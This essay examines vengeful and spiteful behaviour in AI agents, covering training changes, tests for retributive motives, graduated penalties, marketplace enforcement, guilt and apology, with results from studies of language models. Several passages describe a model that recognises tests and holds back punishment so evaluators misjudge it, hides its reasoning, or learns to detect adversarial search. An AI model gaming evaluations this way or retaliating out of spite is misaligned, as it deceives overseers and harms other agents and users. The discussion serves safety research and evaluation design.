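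In Friedman and Singh's trust game, a contractor is deterred from cheating by any penalty above 1 that is certain to follow. An avenger that gives up 0.6 of its own payoff to punish inflicts a penalty of 1.2 if each unit of harm takes 0.5 from its payoff, which is about right. If each unit takes 1, the same avenger inflicts only 0.6 and deters nobody, and if each unit takes 0.05, it inflicts 12. The penalty varies with how much the avenger loses per unit of harm, but it should depend on what the cheat stood to gain.

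A calculating agent can choose the right penalty but has no reason to impose it once the damage is done. A developer could solve this by training the agent to follow a published rule, such as a penalty of 1.2 for each undelivered job and nothing more. If contractors believe the agent will follow the rule, the threat deters them without the agent needing any desire to harm them. The developer could also leave the punishment to someone else.

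### Changes to training

Macé and colleagues propose, but have not tested, several changes to training that might make spite less likely. One is to score agents on their own results instead of their lead over the average of the others. An agent in a group of three can increase that lead by 0.5 points by giving up 1 point to make a rival lose 3, but if it is scored on its own results, doing so only lowers its score by 1.

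The drawback of absolute scores is that, unlike relative scores, they don't cancel out luck that all agents share, such as an unusually hard task. A developer can still cancel it out by comparing agents that attempt the same task separately. Even with absolute scores, agents that sell to the same customers still have a reason to ruin each other. Hammond and colleagues leave open whether any effect of relative scoring would persist after further training or on unfamiliar tasks.

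Developers could also give agents some reward for others' success. If each point a rival earns is worth λ to the agent, the attack above changes the agent's reward by 0.5 − 3λ, so attacking lowers its reward once λ exceeds one sixth. But this also discourages justified punishment and may make the agent easier to exploit. It can also hurt outsiders. In the earlier cartel of eight sellers, a seller that undercuts the others gains about 70, and the others lose about 70 in total. A seller that valued its rivals' profits as much as its own would have no reason to undercut them, and customers would keep paying too much. The reward would also have to include the customers' interests.

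Macé and colleagues would replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games like Chicken, where a reputation for hostility is an advantage. They make an exception for debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Removing competition could make agents less capable. Hammond and colleagues note that self-play was critical to the success of the Go program AlphaGo, and that agents in a 2019 experiment learned sophisticated tool use by playing hide and seek. An agent that never competed for a server in training may also handle its first dispute over one badly. Hammond and colleagues suggest training agents to cooperate in easy situations before they face harder ones.

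Developers could also tell the people who provide demonstrations to avoid revenge, and then filter out any vengeful examples. But revenge and deterrence often look alike, which makes filtering difficult. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 examples of retaliation are vengeful. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest would remove 90 vengeful examples from the training data, along with 180 useful examples of reasonable punishment.

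Even after these changes, a vengeful disposition may remain and rarely show itself. If one situation in 10,000 sets it off, 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses to them. This could expose harsh threats that ordinary training never triggers, but the penalties might only teach a model to recognise the search. Developers also want agents to punish some wrongs, so somebody must decide which responses were spiteful, and Macé and colleagues say that this will require better tests.

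### Tests for a vengeful motive

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) describes a game in which a punisher chooses a harsh, proportionate or lenient punishment for someone who broke an agreement or caused unjustified harm. A lenient punishment may not deter, and a harsh one may do more harm than deterrence requires. But severity alone doesn't show whether the punisher wants revenge or deterrence, because deterrence also requires harsh penalties when few cheats are caught.

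A better test would change the circumstances of the punishment and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

| Circumstance | Deterrent agent | Retributive agent |
|---|---|---|
| The target can never repeat the wrong, but others are watching | Punishes if this will deter the others | Punishes |
| The target can never repeat the wrong, and nobody will find out | Does not punish | Punishes |
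| Punishing costs more than the losses it would prevent | Does not punish | May still punish |
| The wrong was an accident | Punishes only if this will make others more careful | Does not punish if it believes this |

The last row helps distinguish retribution from general spite. If an agent harms a departing target just as much after an accident as after a deliberate wrong, it is probably not reacting to the wrong. It may be spiteful or following a habit.

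Suppose an agent has overwritten another agent's file and, unless punished, will do so three more times, with the victim losing 4 points each time. Punishment would prevent two of these incidents and save the victim 8 points. A victim that punishes only to deter will give up as many as 8 points to punish, but none if the offender is about to shut down and nobody is watching. A retributive victim that also values the punishment itself at 3 points will give up as many as 11 points in the first situation and 3 in the second.

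| Price | Deterrent, offender stays | Deterrent, offender leaves | Retributive, offender stays | Retributive, offender leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishes | Does not | Punishes | Punishes |
| 5 | Punishes | Does not | Punishes | Does not |
| 10 | Does not | Does not | Punishes | Does not |

A test at a price of 5 would not reveal the motive. A price of 10 reveals it when the offender stays, but a deterrent agent that overestimated the danger would act the same way. The clearest evidence comes from testing at a low price when the offender is leaving. The experimenter can then raise the price to measure how strong the motive is.

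Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran a similar test on four language models that are now old. An observer saw one player divide 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the trial. The game was anonymous and played only once, so punishment could not influence later rounds.

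The models punished more often than the 1,017 human participants did, and the price of punishing generally affected them less. Their punishment rate jumped when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high up to 20–10. This resembles retribution, but the models may have been following a rule about unfairness learned from human text. GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose, which neither retribution nor such a rule explains. The models also punished more when they first had to report their emotions, so a test that asks an agent how it feels may produce some of the vengefulness it is supposed to measure.

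A model that recognises a test could mislead the experimenter. Suppose a vengeful model punishes every departing offender when it thinks the situation is real, but holds back in the nine tests out of ten that it recognises. The experimenter sees it punish in 10% of trials, which could easily pass for a deterrent agent's occasional mistakes, but in deployment it would punish every time. It could look even more like a deterrent agent by punishing in tests where punishment would deter. Conversely, a model that thinks the testers want it to enforce rules could appear more vengeful than it is.

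Hammond and colleagues suggest "honeypots", test situations which imply that nobody is monitoring the agent. But the agent may find a perfect opportunity for secret revenge suspicious. Experimenters could hide such opportunities in long periods of ordinary work, or search deployment records for cases where an offender happened to leave. Macé and colleagues also suggest examining the reasoning behind a punishment, although a model that hides its behaviour might hide its reasoning too.

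### Limits on what a victim can do

An agent's motive matters less if rules limit how much it can harm others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified graduated penalties, which increase with the seriousness or number of offences, as a design principle of long-lasting institutions for managing shared resources.

In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) simulated 2,500 players who could contribute any amount to a public good and fine those who contributed too little. Strict fines were almost the same for everyone below a threshold, while graduated fines increased with the shortfall. Graduated fines produced more cooperation when players met at random, but strict fines produced more when players kept the same neighbours.

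Graduated fines reward small improvements. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a player contributes 0.2. With a flat fine of 1, raising the contribution to 0.3 doesn't reduce the fine. With a fine of twice the shortfall, the extra 0.1 reduces it from 0.6 to 0.4.

These simulations may not apply to agents scored on their own results. Players with low scores died sooner, and other players' offspring took their places, so a player could benefit just by hurting a neighbour. Shimao and Nakamaru point out that punishment can evolve in such a model the same way spite does.

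Graduated penalties also fail if offenders can change their identity. Suppose an agent gains 1 by cheating and the fine for a first offence is 0.5. If the agent takes a new name after each offence, it nets 0.5 every time and never faces the heavier fines.

A milder sanction is to refuse to deal with a cheat, which takes away only the benefits of cooperation. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments suggesting that being able to refuse help to those who have wronged others can sustain cooperation, even if people rarely do so. But a victim with only one possible supplier may lose more by refusing to deal than the supplier does.

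Reputation lets strangers refuse to deal with a wrongdoer too, so the victim does not have to punish alone. But an honest agent can then lose many partners at once because of a false accusation. Wen and colleagues mention the effort of monitoring and the risk of misjudging others. García and Traulsen showed in simulations that reputation can also break down when agents judge the same behaviour by different rules.

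### Leaving punishment to others

Agents may also punish on behalf of others. Wen and colleagues simulated players on a grid who fined defectors either among their eight direct neighbours or among the sixteen players just beyond them. Fining the more distant defectors helped the neighbours in between. With a fine of 0.2, this produced full cooperation if each fine cost the punisher less than 0.02, but cooperation disappeared if the cost exceeded 0.1. Players who fined their direct neighbours could sustain some cooperation up to a cost of about 0.15. The model left out two common problems, the punishment of cooperators and retaliation against punishers.

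A pool spreads the cost of punishment over its supporters. But Ohdaira's and Salahshour's simulations showed that free riders can undermine the pool and that defectors can fund their own pools to fine contributors.

A group can also reward cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let language models choose between a group without sanctions and one that allowed both rewards and punishments. The most cooperative models nearly always ended up in the group with sanctions. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in a 2006 experiment. Those people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, but no model punished more than 0.88 times per reward.

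Rewards are less likely than punishments to start a feud, but they can use more resources. A threat that always works never has to be carried out, while giving 1 unit to each of 100 cooperators uses 100 units every round. *Corrupted by Reasoning* questions whether the models understood deterrence or simply preferred pleasant interactions. If they only preferred pleasant interactions, their cooperation might not survive a determined cheat.

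A third party, such as the company that runs a marketplace, could instead cut off a rule-breaker's access. Suppose a contractor earns 1 for an honest job and 2 for cheating, and can expect nine more jobs. Cheating earns it an extra 1 but risks the 9 it would earn from those jobs, so the marketplace only has to catch and ban more than one cheat in nine to deter it. The threat is credible even if no client wants revenge, and a banned agent can't retaliate through the marketplace. Sasaki and Uchida's simulations of expulsion support the basic idea.

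However, the enforcer could abuse this power. An honest contractor would pay up to 9 to avoid a false ban, and a marketplace that sold its own agents' services could ban their competitors. Shorter bans reduce the danger but also weaken deterrence. If a ban cost the contractor only 2, the enforcer could extort no more than 2, but it would have to catch more than half of all cheats to deter cheating. Published penalties, evidence that others can check, and appeals to somebody with no stake in the outcome would help protect honest agents.

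Pausing the agents may sometimes be enough. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require systems to pause their interactions when their behaviour crosses set limits, much as trading halted temporarily during the 2010 market crash. If two agents exchanged a blow every ten seconds, a limit of five blows would stop them within a minute, without anyone first having to decide who was to blame. But a losing agent could provoke a pause to delay its rival.

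### Guilt, apology and forgiveness

Victims have less need to punish if wrongdoers penalise themselves. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025) models guilt as a reduction that an agent makes to its own payoff after doing harm. An earlier version of the paper, *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), describes the model. Agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and those prone to guilt begin by defecting. Some then switch to cooperation, while others keep defecting and lose some payoff each time. Agents with "social" guilt feel none towards a partner that defects without guilt, but they give up a little extra payoff to observe how the partner feels.

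An example is ten rounds of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a guilt cost of 2 and an observation cost of 0.1. Two agents with social guilt defect once, lose 2.1 each and then cooperate for nine rounds, so each earns 18 − 2.1 = 15.9. Against a constant defector that feels no guilt, an agent with social guilt keeps defecting and loses only the observation cost of 0.1 per round, or 1 in total. The defector earns 0 against both agents with social guilt and other defectors. The invasion threshold is therefore 1/16.9, or about 6%, close to that of tit-for-tat in the earlier example. An agent that feels guilty regardless of its partner does much worse against the defector. It loses 2 after its first defection and 1 in each of the nine rounds in which it then cooperates, for a total payoff of −11.

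Guilt must reduce an agent's payoff by more than cooperation does. If the guilt penalty were only 0.5 per defection, an agent that saved 1 by defecting would still come out ahead. But when the penalty is larger, unconditional cooperators do better than agents with social guilt, because they never incur it for an opening defection. Defectors can then exploit the cooperators. In a population where everyone can meet, Cimpeanu and colleagues find the most cooperation when the guilt penalty is close to c, the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating, and observation reduces payoffs only slightly. Guilt survives over a much wider range of these losses when agents interact only with their neighbours and can form clusters.

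Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* points out that the simulations test whether guilt can spread once it exists, not how it first appears. Agents with social guilt also retaliate in the broad sense, because they withhold cooperation from partners that feel no guilt. But they don't sacrifice their own payoffs to harm anyone or need to value harm.

Other agents must be able to tell real guilt from pretence. In the Science News article, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock says that a chatbot loses almost nothing by apologising, and that a misaligned AI might feign remorse and then do wrong again. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) explains that requiring a sacrifice can make an apology credible, because an offender that intends to cooperate for a long time gains more from forgiveness than one that plans to defect again.

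Suppose two players of the donation game expect to play ten more rounds. A sincere offender gains 20 if its partner forgives it, while an insincere one gains 3 from defecting once more before its partner stops cooperating for good. If apologizing reduces the offender's payoff by 5, it is worthwhile only for the sincere offender. If the partner can also spot half of all insincere apologies, the expected gain from a false one falls to 1.5, so a reduction of 2 is enough to deter it.

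If the apology includes compensation, what the offender gives up goes to the victim instead of being wasted. Defecting on a cooperator earns the offender 3 instead of 2 and leaves the victim with −1 instead of 2. Transferring 3 to the victim restores its payoff to 2 and leaves the offender with 0, less than it would have earned by cooperating, so deliberate defection is no longer worthwhile. Compensation also makes forgiveness safer. A generous tit-for-tat player could forgive offenders that compensate their victims and retaliate against those that don't, instead of forgiving at random.

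In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow apologies with cooperation. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each apologise, and then asked both for their next move. The table covers cases where one copy had defected while the other cooperated, and the defector then apologised without paying anything.

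| Model | Offender cooperated next | Victim cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

When Claude didn't apologise for such a defection, it then cooperated only 41% of the time, so its apologies carried some information. Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, yet its victims defected more than half the time. Mistral often apologised when it was the victim. Both copies then defected in all 30 of these games in which they knew nothing of earlier rounds.

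In a second experiment, an agent could add compensation to its apology by taking over some of its partner's penalty points. When an agent did this after a one-sided defection, pairs of GPT-5.5 or Gemini agents went on to cooperate, but pairs of Claude or Mistral agents did not. The agents chose whether to compensate, so the results do not prove that compensation caused the cooperation. The compensation was also only points in a prompt. A deployed agent might have to use its user's money, so the user would need to decide in advance how much it could spend.
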